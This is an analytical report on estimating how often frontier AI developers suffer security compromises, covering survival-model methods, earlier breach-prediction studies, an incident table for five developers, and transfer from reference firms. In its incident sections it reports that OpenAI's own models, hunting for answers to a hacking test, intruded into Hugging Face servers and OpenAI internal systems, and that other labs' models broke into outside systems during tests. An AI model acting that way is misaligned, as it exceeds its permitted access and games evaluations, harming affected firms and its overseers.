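The extreme data sets are those with separation, where a covariate perfectly divides firms with events from firms without them. Suppose firm H, the only lower-value firm among the twelve invented firms to have a known compromise, had instead left the study at year 6 without one. All three remaining events would be at high-value firms, and the estimated hazard ratio would be infinite. Software may report a huge number with a huge standard error, or stop with a warning. The evidence that strategic value matters would still be weak, because all three events would fall at high-value firms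 about 9 percent of the time even if it made no difference.

A method that David Firth proposed in 1993 gives a finite estimate. It adds a term to the log-likelihood that equals half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. When each group has a constant hazard, this amounts to adding half an event to each group:

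hazard = (events + 0.5) / firm-years.

Without firm H's event, Firth's method gives a hazard of 3.5/38 for the high-value group and 0.5/47 for the lower-value group, a ratio of 8.7. With that event included, as in the original invented data, the method lowers the ratio from 3.7 to 2.9. The estimate remains imprecise, so the analyst should still report the interval.

Other penalties shrink the coefficients toward zero more strongly. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, and the lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values, which can remove a covariate entirely. Wang and colleagues list penalized versions of Cox's model among its standard variants. The analyst usually chooses the strength of the penalty by testing several values on firms left out of the fitting. If the characteristics don't help predict compromise, a strong penalty gives every firm nearly the same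 forecast rate.

### One campaign, many victims

Schoenfeld's formula treats events as independent, but a single attack campaign can compromise many firms through the same flaw. Suppose 30 of a study's 66 events come from one campaign against users of a file-transfer program. If those 30 provide only as much information as a single event, the study effectively has 37, and the smallest ratio it can reliably detect between equal groups rises from 2 to about 2.5.

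The campaign could also bias the estimates. If hospitals happened to use the program more than other firms, the model would give healthcare a high hazard ratio that might not apply to the next campaign. The analyst can check for this by refitting the model without the largest campaign. The analyst can also calculate standard errors that allow for related events within a campaign.

Campaigns can make a test on left-out firms misleading too. If some of a campaign's victims are in the fitting data and others are in the test data, the model can score well by identifying the kind of firm that used the affected program. Keeping all of a campaign's victims in the same set avoids this problem. Testing on later years usually avoids it too, and is closer to how an AI developer would use the model.

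### Comparing two models on the twelve firms

The simplest test of strategic value compares one constant hazard for all twelve firms with separate hazards for the high-value and lower-value groups. The log-likelihood is −16.2 with one hazard and −15.5 with two. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference, or 1.5 using the unrounded values. If strategic value had no effect, a statistic at least this large would occur about 22 percent of the time.

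The Akaike information criterion (AIC) compares the models as forecasting tools. It equals twice the number of estimated parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower is better. It penalizes each extra parameter because even an irrelevant covariate raises the likelihood-ratio statistic by about 1 on average in the data used for fitting, and makes forecasts for new firms worse by about the same amount. The pooled rate has an AIC of 34.5 and the two-group model has 34.9, so the pooled rate is slightly better.

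A more direct test is to leave out one firm at a time, estimate the hazards from the other eleven, and score the forecast for the omitted firm. Each firm's log score is the logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the forecast assigned to its record, so higher scores are better.

The two-group model fails this test completely when firm H is the one left out. The remaining lower-value firms have no events, so the model estimates their hazard as zero and gives no chance to a compromise that did happen. The score is minus infinity. Adding half an event to each group, as Firth's method does, makes the comparison possible:

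| Forecast | Total log score for left-out firms |
|---|---|
| Pooled rate, with half an event added | −17.3 |
| Separate rates, with half an event added to each group | −17.9 |

The pooled rate predicts slightly better, which agrees with the AIC comparison. But with four events, a gap of 0.6 is far too small to show that strategic value is irrelevant, and one more compromise at a high-value firm could reverse the gap.

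A covariate can start to improve forecasts well before it becomes statistically significant. If two groups are the same size and one has twice the rate of the other, using each group's correct rate instead of the pooled rate improves the log score by about 0.057 per event. Error in estimating the extra coefficient from d events lowers the score by roughly 1/(2d) per event. On average, including the covariate therefore improves forecasts once there are about nine events, far fewer than the 66 needed to detect the difference reliably. With a ratio of 1.3, it takes about 59 events for the covariate to improve forecasts.

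Irrelevant covariates quickly eliminate this advantage. With five of them alongside one useful covariate whose hazard ratio is 2, the model needs about 53 events to match the pooled rate. A study with 31 events could therefore forecast worse than the pooled rate even though one of its characteristics doubles the hazard. Penalizing the coefficients reduces this problem, as does choosing two or three covariates in advance.

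### A good ranking can come with wrong rates

Many prediction studies report only how well a model ranks firms. For survival data, the usual measure is the concordance index. Among pairs of firms in which one is known to have had its event first, the index is the share in which the model gave that firm the higher hazard, with ties counted as half. The twelve firms have 33 such pairs. Strategic value ranks 15 correctly, 3 incorrectly, and 15 as ties, so its index is 0.68. The pooled rate gives every firm the same hazard, so it always scores 0.5.

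Strategic value therefore looks useful by this measure, although it made the forecasts for left-out firms slightly worse. The two results differ partly because the index of 0.68 was calculated on the same firms that suggested the ranking, and partly because the index ignores the size of the forecasts. If a model predicts 10 percent a year for firms whose true hazard is 5 percent, and 2 percent for firms whose true hazard is 1 percent, it ranks the two groups correctly but predicts twice the true rate for both.

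An AI developer that plans around a predicted annual chance of compromise needs the predictions to be calibrated, meaning that predicted rates match observed ones. To check calibration, the analyst adds up the test firms' predicted cumulative hazards over the time each was at risk, which gives the expected number of events, and compares this with the actual number. If the predicted rate is 10 percent a year over 400 firm-years, the expected number is 40. If only 20 events occur, the predicted rates are probably about double what they should be. The analyst should repeat the comparison within bands of predicted risk, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total.

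This check has to use firms that weren't used to fit the model. On the fitting data, the two-group model's predictions match the observed counts exactly (three events at high-value firms and one at the others), because its rates were estimated by dividing those counts by firm-years. Even on new firms, the check covers only known compromises, so a well-calibrated model still needs adjusting for detection.

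### What made bankruptcy easier to predict

Shumway's bankruptcy study is the classic case in which firm-level hazards forecast bankruptcy better than models that use a single snapshot of each firm, including well-known ones by Altman (1968) and Zmijewski (1984). Shumway combined accounting ratios with three stock-market measures: the firm's market size, its past returns, and how much its returns varied for reasons specific to the firm. This model made more accurate forecasts on data not used to fit it. Chava and Jarrow's *Bankruptcy Prediction with Industry Effects* (2004) confirmed its advantage over Altman's and Zmijewski's models with a larger bankruptcy database covering 1962 to 1999.

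Shumway's result is good evidence for handling time correctly, but it does not directly show that a firm-level model of compromises would beat a pooled rate, because Shumway compared the hazard model with other models that used firm characteristics. The hazard model also had better predictors, some of them based on stock prices, so the method did not produce all of the improvement. A stock price reflects what many investors believe about a company's chance of failing. No comparable measure exists for security, and private AI developers have no public stock price.

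Bankruptcy researchers also had far more events. Shumway's 300 bankruptcies would give a model with ten covariates 30 events per covariate, and are enough to detect a hazard ratio of about 1.4 between two groups of equal size. Chava and Jarrow found that industry affects both the baseline risk and the strength of other predictors. Estimating a separate effect of size or spending for each sector would multiply the number of coefficients, and few security studies would have enough events to estimate them.

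### Attempts to predict breaches at individual organizations

In the best-known attempt, *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Yang Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) collected 258 measurements of organizations' networks from outside, such as the share of invalid security certificates and the number of addresses on spam blacklists. They also gathered reports of more than 1,000 incidents from mid-2013 to the end of 2014. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the earlier incidents and tested it on the later ones. It flagged about 90 percent of the organizations that had an incident and 10 percent of those with no reported incident.

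This is strong evidence that outside measurements can distinguish likely victims from other organizations, but the model's output is not an annual probability. Liu and colleagues trained it on roughly equal numbers of victims and non-victims, although victims made up well under 1 percent of the organizations in their data. If 1 percent of organizations have an incident in a year, a test with these error rates would flag 0.9 percent of all organizations correctly and 9.9 percent incorrectly, so only about 8 percent of the flagged organizations would have an incident.

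The analyst can correct for the artificial mix if the outputs are accurate within the training sample. If a model trained on equal numbers gives an output of 0.85, the odds are 5.7 to 1. Multiplying these by the real odds of an incident, 1 to 99 in this example, gives a probability of about 5 percent. The correction requires a separate estimate of the average rate, so even a good classifier needs the pooled rate.

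Liu and colleagues also say their method is not aimed at highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives. They interpret its output as closer to an organization's chance of falling victim if someone targets it. The incidents included website defacements and attacks that flood a site with traffic, and only 16 of those in their largest database were espionage. The model gave a high score to Sony Pictures, which had one of the largest breaches of 2014, but one success is weak evidence about attacks by states, especially since the model also flagged a tenth of all non-victims.

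In *Scoring the Unscorables*, Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025) built a newer model that uses only the software and services visible on an organization's website. They trained it on 1,748 sites of organizations with an incident and 3,971 others, using two sets of incidents, one of malware, hacking and social engineering and one of ransomware. A random victim scored higher than a random non-victim 92.3 percent of the time for the first set and 86.7 percent for ransomware. This fell to 79.3 percent when a model trained on the first set was tested on ransomware. The rule for what counts as an event therefore affects prediction as well as counting, and a model of ordinary breaches could do even worse at predicting the theft of model weights.

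Part of the accuracy probably comes from how the sample was put together. The victims came from incident reports, while the non-victims came from a list of popular websites. Sector alone gave 90.7 percent accuracy on the first set, largely because so many of its victims were in education. Adding the website data raised this to 94.9 percent, so the technology does seem to carry information beyond sector. Sarabi and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the two sources could help the model, and tried to reduce them by excluding sites with no privacy policy.

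The model's outputs matched the observed share of victims closely, but victims made up 31 percent of the sample. If the real rate were 2 percent a year, an output of 50 percent would correspond to a yearly risk of about 4 percent. The main data were also collected after the incidents, so a victim could already have changed its website in response. Accuracy fell when the model used archived pages from before each incident. Sarabi and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in the archive, and they have good evidence, because limiting the current data to the features available in the archive lowered accuracy nearly as much.

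Models based on business characteristics are closer to what an AI developer would need. *Prioritizing Security Spending* (Sarabi, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2015) examined how the mix of incident types varies with details of a business. That mix can help a firm divide its budget between defenses, but it gives no annual rate without a separate estimate of the chance of having an incident at all. *Risky business* (2016), by the same researchers, extended the question to a company's overall risk of a breach.

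One firm-level study did test the timing of its forecasts. *Modeling the Risk of Data Breach Incidents at the Firm Level*, by Ikegami and Kikuchi, fitted a separate distribution to the intervals between incidents at each of 391 Japanese organizations with at least four incidents. It then predicted a date by which each organization had a 70 percent chance of having its next incident. Only 55 percent had one by then. With 391 forecasts, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. A more likely explanation is that each model had two parameters, which sometimes had to be estimated from only two intervals.

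Ikegami and Kikuchi also estimated that the average organization has an 11 percent chance of an incident within a year. They assigned a chance of zero to organizations that had never reported an incident, and averaged this with the 55 percent average for organizations with repeated incidents. This treats censored organizations as having no risk, so 11 percent is not a usable forecast for a firm with no known compromise.

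Westland's *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* tested whether audits of US companies' internal controls predict breaches. It matched 213 breaches to 184 of 3,398 listed companies. The hazard model implied that an adverse audit opinion raises the frequency of breaches by around 8.5 percent. If that is a hazard ratio of 1.085, detecting it would take about 4,700 events even if half the companies had adverse opinions. Only about 2 percent had them by 2009, so around 60,000 events would be needed. The estimate may be right, but 213 breaches are too few to distinguish it from no effect.

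Westland also concluded that company size has little influence on breaches, partly because size explained only 1 to 5 percent of the variance in regressions. Variance explained is a poor test for rare events. If half of companies have a 1 percent annual chance of a breach and the other half have a 10 percent chance, the difference between the two groups explains only about 4 percent of the variance in who is breached that year. A log score would show the tenfold difference much more clearly.

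None of these studies uses new firms to compare a calibrated firm-level rate of first known compromise with a pooled rate. The studies give good reason to think that firm characteristics help identify likely victims, but it is uncertain how much those characteristics would improve the estimate of the annual chance of compromise that an AI developer uses for planning.

### A checklist for reviewers

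- **Events:** How many first known compromises are there in total, and how many in the smallest group? How many remain if each campaign counts once?
- **Covariates:** Did the analyst choose them before looking at the compromises? Characteristics that the analyst tried and dropped also count toward the total.
- **Separation:** Does any group have no events? If so, the report should give a penalized estimate and its interval.
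- **Timing:** Does every measurement come from before the intrusion, and from comparable dates for firms without one?
- **Test firms:** Did the analyst test the model on later years or other firms, with each campaign's victims kept together?
- **Benchmark:** Did the pooled rate use firm-years, and did the analyst score it on the same test firms as the model?
- **Calibration:** How many events did the model expect among the test firms, and how many occurred? A concordance index does not answer this.
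- **Sampling:** If victims are more common in the data than in reality, did the analyst correct the predicted probabilities?
- **Stability:** Does the model still beat the pooled rate without its largest campaign, or without any single firm?

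## The record of compromises at frontier AI developers

As of December 2026, a study of AI developers alone would have very little data. Five leading developers have a combined history of about 17 years, counted from when each first offered a chat model to the public. That history includes five, two or no first known compromises, depending on which events count as a compromise.

### The developers and their entry dates

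The list of firms should come from a source unrelated to breaches. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of companies' safety practices, covered nine firms in July 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

The date of the list affects which compromises are counted. The December 2025 edition, which Cumming (2025) announced, had eight companies and did not include Mistral. Mistral had a breach in May 2026 and was on the list by July. The breach probably had nothing to do with its addition, but an analyst who used the older list would lose one of the two events under the middle rule below. A 2026 list is also more likely to include companies that lasted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, names Inflection-2 alongside GPT-4 as a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations,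 the basic calculations of training, but its developer, Inflection, is not one of the nine companies.

Epoch AI's review focused on developers with enough hardware for such training, including Microsoft, NVIDIA and ByteDance. If the cohort included Microsoft, the analyst would have to decide whether to count compromises of its subsidiaries, because the May 2026 attacks that Notebookcheck describes also affected internal repositories at GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

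The counts below cover only OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek. Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai still need a systematic search for incidents. Until then, they count as neither compromised nor censored, because calling them censored would assume that a search had found no compromise.

Each developer's clock starts in the month it first offered a chat model to the public.

| Developer | Entry | Months to December 2026 |
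|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2022 | 49 |
| Anthropic | March 2023 | 45 |
| Mistral | September 2023 | 39 |
| xAI | November 2023 | 37 |
| DeepSeek | November 2023 | 37 |

The total is 207 months, or 17.3 years. The starting rule matters most for OpenAI. Wikipedia's *List of large language models* dates the company's first GPT model to June 2018, and starting there would add more than four years without a known compromise. A rule based on computing power could remove OpenAI from the study. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first model above 10^25 operations, and the breach of OpenAI's internal forum could have come earlier that year, before the company's entry date.

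### What happened at each developer

The broad rule counts any exposure of a developer's data, models or systems, including accidents. The middle rule counts only cases where an outsider entered the developer's own internal systems, and the narrow rule counts only cases where an outside intruder took model weights.

| Developer and date | Became public | What was exposed or reached | Who | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
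|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | July 2024 | Internal employee forum | Outside hacker | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | January 2025 | Database of chat logs and secret keys | Wiz, a security firm | Yes | If researchers count | No |
| xAI, 2025 (two leaks) | 2025 | Access keys to its models, some of them private | Accidents by insiders | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | November 2025 | Customer details held by the supplier Mixpanel | Outside attacker | If suppliers count | No | No |
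| Anthropic, spring 2026 (two leaks) | Spring 2026 | Details of the Mythos model; source code | Accidents | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | April 2026 | Use of Mythos, reportedly through a vendor | Small group including a contractor | Yes | If suppliers count | No |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | April 2026 | Unreleased models | Accident | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | May 2026 | Some internal code repositories | Outside attackers | Yes | Yes | No |
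| Mistral, May 2026 | May 2026 | Codebase management system | Outside attackers | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | By August 2026 | Internal systems and 956 stored secrets | OpenAI's own models | Yes | If insiders count | No |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | September 2026 | Employee accounts and private code repository | Hacktron's researchers | Yes | If researchers count | No |

The DeepSeek database was open to anyone on the internet. Wiz found more than a million lines of logs in it and told the company, which promptly closed it. *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* (Nolan, 2025) reported the discovery at the end of January. Other people could have found the database first, but Wiz is the only known visitor, so the exposure does not count under the middle rule, which requires an intruder.

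The xAI leaks raise the same question, because a working key makes unauthorized use possible but does not prove that it happened. BeyondMachines' *xAI employee leaked private API key on GitHub exposing internal LLMs* describes a key that stayed public for about two months. It would have let outsiders query private models, some apparently built to work with data from SpaceX and Tesla. A second leaked key gave access to models including Grok-4, according to Tom's Guide's *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk*.

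An attacker exported the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some OpenAI customers from the systems of Mixpanel, an OpenAI supplier. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) states that the attacker did not enter OpenAI's systems or obtain chats, passwords or payment details. Three weeks later, OpenAI corrected its description of who was affected, adding some ChatGPT users to the users of its developer service. An analyst should therefore recheck early disclosures before finalizing how an incident is coded.

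Anthropic's first exposure in the table was a publicly accessible database that revealed the existence of Mythos. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that the company later exposed nearly 2,000 source code files for about three hours. In a more serious case in April 2026, a few members of a private online chat reportedly used Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the group still had access about two weeks later and had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment.

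The Mythos case is difficult to classify because the group gained use of the model but not its weights, and one member was already a contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes a security executive who believes China must have breached the model too, but that is an opinion about what is likely and should not be recorded as an event. The Information reported that, hours after Anthropic's statement, OpenAI accidentally made several unreleased models available in its Codex app, which counts only under the broad rule.

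In May 2026, one campaign affected two developers, OpenAI and Mistral. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal code repositories and the theft of a small amount of credential material, with no evidence of later misuse. The sources on Mistral differ. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* quotes the company's confirmation that attackers compromised a codebase management system, and reports the attackers' claim to have 450 repositories for sale. Mistral's advisory (2026) reports one affected developer device and no impact on the company's global infrastructure. The main count includes Mistral based only on the company's confirmation, and a strict analyst could reasonably leave it out.

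Hacktron's entry into OpenAI took place in July 2026 and became public in September. The three researchers, who used Anthropic's Claude, reached OpenAI employees' accounts and showed that they could propose a change to the company's main code repository. Reports differ on how much they saw. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) says they stopped without examining source code. 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says they read files in the repository, which held no model weights.

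It is also uncertain whether the test was fully authorized. 第一财经's *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026) calls it authorized because the team took part in OpenAI's bug bounty program, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The Express Tribune points out that the program did not cover the outside forum software through which the team first got in. The event rule should therefore specify whether a later reward makes access authorized.

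The table excludes one 2026 case. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that xAI's coding assistant sent users' entire code repositories to storage xAI controlled. This was a serious privacy problem, but nobody gained access to xAI's own systems or assets.

Seven of the eleven rows date from 2026, and six are about OpenAI. Attacks may be becoming more successful, or OpenAI may be an unusually attractive target. The counts could also reflect disclosure practices, since according to 张, OpenAI published previously undisclosed incidents and a new disclosure policy in September 2026.

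### Does Hugging Face belong in the cohort?

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was hacked in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with public models. The company did not yet know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the intruders as its own models, which had been looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability. Axios later reported that the models had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

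This was plainly an intrusion into internal systems, but it falls outside the cohort because Hugging Face is not one of the institute's nine companies. Hugging Face is also not among the 13 companies in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Adding it because of the intrusion would mean selecting a firm by its outcome. A study could reasonably also cover companies that host AI models, but it would then have to include all of them, even those with no known compromise.

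The same models also entered OpenAI's internal systems without authorization, so the episode compromised two firms, of which only OpenAI is in the cohort. Whether it counts for OpenAI depends on how the rule treats insiders. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models broke into outside systems during tests. Those incidents count as compromises of the companies that were broken into, not of Anthropic or Meta.

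### Events and firm-years under each rule

Under the broad rule, the first known exposures came 3 months after entry for OpenAI, 14 for DeepSeek, 16 for xAI, 32 for Mistral and 37 for Anthropic. For these figures, the forum breach is dated to the midpoint of its possible dates and xAI's first leak to March 2025. Under the middle rule, only OpenAI and Mistral have an event, and the other three firms contribute their full observation time.

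| Rule | First known compromises | Firm-years at risk | Rate per year | 95% interval | Developers still censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 5 | 8.5 | 59% | 19% to 137% | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | 12.8 | 16% | 2% to 56% | 3 |
| Narrow | 0 | 17.3 | 0% | Up to 17% (one-sided) | 5 |

The middle-rule rate implies an annual chance of about 14 percent, but the estimate is very uncertain. If the true hazard were only 5 percent a year, five firms with these entry dates would still together have two or more events about 18 percent of the time.

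The broad rate is the least reliable of the three, even though it has the most events. Small leaks get little coverage, so the record could easily be missing an earlier one. If Anthropic had a minor exposure six months after entry, the broad rate would rise from 59 to 85 percent a year. All five developers also have a known exposure, so calculating the rate from them alone is much like calculating it only from firms in a breach database.

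The four developers left out would add about 15 firm-years. If a search found no compromises at any of them, the broad rate would fall to 21 percent a year and the middle rate to 7 percent. Those are the lowest possible rates for the nine-company cohort, given the incidents already counted.

### Supplier breaches, researchers and other close calls

The middle-rule rate changes more than fivefold with decisions that reasonable analysts could make differently. Each row below changes only what it describes.

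| Version of the middle rule | First known compromises | Firm-years | Rate per year | Developers still censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 2 | 12.8 | 16% | 3 |
| Count authorized researchers | 2 | 12.8 | 16% | 3 |
| Count all researchers | 3 | 10.9 | 27% | 2 |
| Count supplier breaches | 3 | 12.2 | 25% | 2 |
| Count supplier breaches and all researchers | 4 | 10.3 | 39% | 1 |
| Leave out Mistral's incident | 1 | 13.4 | 7% | 4 |
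| Start OpenAI's clock with its first GPT model | 2 | 17.3 | 12% | 3 |
| Remove OpenAI because its breach came before entry | 1 | 12.6 | 8% | 3 |

Hacktron's entry does not change the first-event rate, because OpenAI had left the risk set more than three years earlier. Mixpanel has no effect for the same reason, so the supplier row changes only because of Mythos. Among the cases involving researchers, only Wiz's access to DeepSeek's database would change the rate, because DeepSeek would then count as an event instead of a censored firm.

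A supplier breach can matter even when it adds no new event to the record. Fortune (2026) reported that hackers claimed up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the group that used Mythos drew on information about Anthropic from that breach. It would therefore be wrong to treat the Mercor breach and the group's use of Mythos as independent events, even under a rule that counts both.

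A count of all compromises would be more sensitive to whether Hacktron is included. Outsiders entered the five developers' internal systems three times in 17.3 firm-years, a rate of 17 percent a year. Including Hacktron raises the rate to 23 percent. But two of the three entries were part of the May 2026 campaign, so the count contains less information than three independent entries would.

### No confirmed theft of weights in these incidents

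None of the incidents in the table is a confirmed theft of model weights by an outside intruder, so all five developers are censored under the narrow rule. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 17 percent a year on the rate of such thefts.

This bound is probably too low for a company that keeps its weights secret. DeepSeek and Mistral publish the weights of many of their models, so an intruder has much less reason to steal them. Counting only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI leaves 10.9 firm-years and raises the bound to 27 percent.

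Undetected thefts weaken the bound further. If only one theft in five became known, the bound would be 87 percent a year for the five developers and 137 percent for the three that mostly keep their weights secret. With bounds that high, the absence of known thefts rules out almost no theft rate that an AI developer would want to plan for.

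## Applying a model of other firms to AI developers

The five AI developers had two first known intrusions in 12.8 firm-years, which is consistent with almost any rate that a developer might plan for. Other firms have much longer records, so an analyst can fit a hazard model to a reference cohort of non-AI firms, enter an AI developer's characteristics, and compare the predicted rate with the AI developers' record so far.

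### From the reference cohort to a prediction

Technology, semiconductor and defense firms are the most plausible reference cohort. Technology firms use many of the same cloud services and code libraries as AI developers, semiconductor firms own designs that foreign governments want, and defense firms have long been targets of espionage. The analyst should leave AI developers out of the cohort so that their record can be used to test the model. A technology firm that later began training frontier models can stay in the cohort until that date and be censored then.

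The cohort must also include enough firms that resemble the developers. *Calibrated Transfer Learning for Survival Prediction and Treatment Inference* (2026), which adapts survival predictions from a historical group to a new one, assumes a similar condition to show that the predictions stay accurate. A cohort of a thousand small software firms and one large defense contractor would not meet it, because the estimated effect of strategic value would depend on the contractor alone.

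Next, the analyst fits the model using the same definition of a compromise for every firm, such as intrusion into internal systems, and two or three covariates chosen in advance. The analyst has to score AI developers by the same rules as the other firms. If defense firms get a point for export-controlled products, an AI developer can't get that point just because its models seem important.

In an invented example, the model gives a small firm with little strategic value a hazard of 4 percent a year. Being large doubles the hazard, and high strategic value triples it. The prediction for a large AI developer with high strategic value is

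4% × 2 × 3 = 24% a year,

which is an annual chance of about 21 percent.

The 4 percent and the two ratios may not fit AI developers. *Risk Projection for Time-to-event Outcome Leveraging Summary Statistics With Source Individual-level Data* (2020) explains that a model fitted to healthy people gives too low a baseline for the general population, and that the hazard ratios may need correcting too. The most direct way to correct the baseline is to refit the model on data from the new group, but there is very little such data for AI developers.

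A less demanding option is to keep the reference cohort's hazard ratios and estimate only a new baseline from the developers' record. But if every developer had the same size and strategic value, the result would be their number of events divided by their firm-years. The reference cohort would help only to distinguish developers that differ in size or strategic value.

The ratios may also depend on how long a firm has been a target. Lee, Ghosh and Yang (2022) extended their method to cases where hazards are not proportional, meaning that their ratio changes over time, in *Transporting survival of an HIV clinical trial to the external target populations*. In the invented example, the ratio of 3 might be an average of 5 in a firm's first years as a target and 2 later. The prediction for a young developer would then be 40 percent a year.

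### Beyond the range of the data

AI developers may have more strategic value than any firm in the cohort. Suppose the analyst scores strategic value in points, every reference firm scores 0 or 1, and each point triples the hazard. Suppose also that the effect of one point on the log hazard has a standard error of 0.5, which takes about 25 events if a fifth of the firms score 1. For a firm with x points the standard error is 0.5x, so the 95 percent limits lie a factor of

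exp(1.96 × 0.5x)

above and below the prediction.

| Developer's score | Predicted hazard per year | Factor either way | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 2.7 | 9% to 64% |
| 2 | 72% | 7.1 | 10% to 511% |

For a score of 2, the limits correspond to an annual chance of 10 percent to more than 99 percent, a range too wide to be useful for planning.

Even these limits are too narrow, because they leave out the error in the baseline and in the size ratio and are based on the assumption that the second point triples the hazard as the first did. If the effect levels off after one point, the hazard for a score of 2 is 24 percent, not 72. If attackers save their best people and tools for the most valuable targets, it could be well above 72 percent. It is impossible to tell from this cohort which is right because none of its firms scores 2, and adding more firms that score 0 or 1 would not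 help.

### Checking the prediction against the developers' record

Suppose AI developers had a combined 30 firm-years with no known compromise (also an invented figure). At a hazard of 24 percent a year, the probability of such a record would be exp(−0.24 × 30), or about 0.0007, so the prediction would look badly wrong.

This check assumes that compromises at AI developers are as likely to become known as those at reference firms. If they are only one-fifth as likely, the hazard of a known compromise is 4.8 percent a year and the probability of the record is 0.24, which is too high to rule out the prediction.

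| Ratio for strategic value | Predicted hazard | Probability of no known event, equal detection | Probability of no known event, one-fifth detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.008 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.0007 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.000006 | 0.09 |

A fivefold difference is possible if skilled state intruders make up a much larger share of the threat to AI developers than to other firms. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, a Russian espionage group hid malicious code in updates to widely used software. The group had about 14 months of undetected access to its victims, according to *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). But those victims included Microsoft, Cisco and the security firm FireEye, so detection can be slow at technology firms too. The check depends on the difference between the two groups of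 firms, which nobody has measured.

The analyst can combine the prediction with the record. *External Risk Prediction Informed Bayesian Survival Analysis* (2026) presents a model for this, which allows for a different baseline hazard and for sampling error in the outside predictions. A rough version needs only the prior from the section on simple rates. Four events would give a standard error of about 0.5, so a prediction of 24 percent with that error is equivalent to four events in 16.7 firm-years. Adding 30 event-free firm-years lowers the estimate to 4/46.7, or 8.6 percent. If detection at AI developers is one-fifth as likely, those 30 years count as only six, and the estimate is 17.6 percent, about twice as high.

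Under the intrusion rule, the developers' actual record contains two first known compromises in 12.8 firm-years. The expected number is about three at an annual hazard of 24 percent and about 0.5 at 4 percent. Two compromises are 2.8 times as likely at the higher hazard, which is weak evidence for it. The comparison tests the model only if the analyst chose the covariates without looking at the developers' incidents.

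### What transfer has in its favor

One argument for transfer is that it handles exposure properly, but so does a pooled rate per firm-year, which needs fewer assumptions.

Transfer also makes the assumptions visible. Someone who thinks 3 is too high a ratio for strategic value can replace it with 1.5 and get 12 percent a year. An expert's unexplained guess of 24 percent gives a critic nothing to adjust. However, a visible assumption can still be untested, and people may repeat the 24 percent without mentioning the assumption. This is a problem with how analysts publish results, and giving a range would reduce it.

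The best argument against a pooled rate, which treats all firms alike, is that differences between firms clearly affect whom attackers choose. The SolarWinds intruders had a way into 18,000 organizations but installed further malware at only a little over 200, which they picked as high-value targets. All 18,000 had the same weakness, so the intruders' interest in what each one held must explain much of their choice.

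Critics can object that the analyst has only weak proxies for the attackers' list of targets, such as mentions of trade secrets. But a weak proxy usually makes the ratio too small, so the prediction would still tend to move in the right direction from the pooled rate.

### What can go wrong

**No other firm is quite comparable to a frontier AI developer.** A defense contractor may hold equally valuable secrets, but it usually works under government security rules and doesn't offer a public chat service to millions of people. The analyst can at least test whether the model transfers between sectors by fitting it to technology and semiconductor firms and using it to predict the number of first known compromises at defense firms. If it predicts 20 and 60 occur, it has failed the test. Passing would be encouraging, but AI developers could still differ more from the technology and semiconductor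 firms than defense firms do.

Strategic value and security are changing quickly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A covariate defined by a fixed amount of computing power would therefore soon be out of date.

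Attackers' incentives are changing too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report, describes how stricter customer checks and defenses against copying a model through its outputs make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. On the defensive side, OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

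Using current covariates and forecasting only one year ahead deals with part of this problem. Security may also change more slowly than hiring news suggests. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) cites the former White House official Brianna Rosen, who wants developers to isolate their systems and restrict employees' access. Those measures could slow model development, so companies have a reason to delay them. But updating the covariates can't correct a hazard ratio that has changed.

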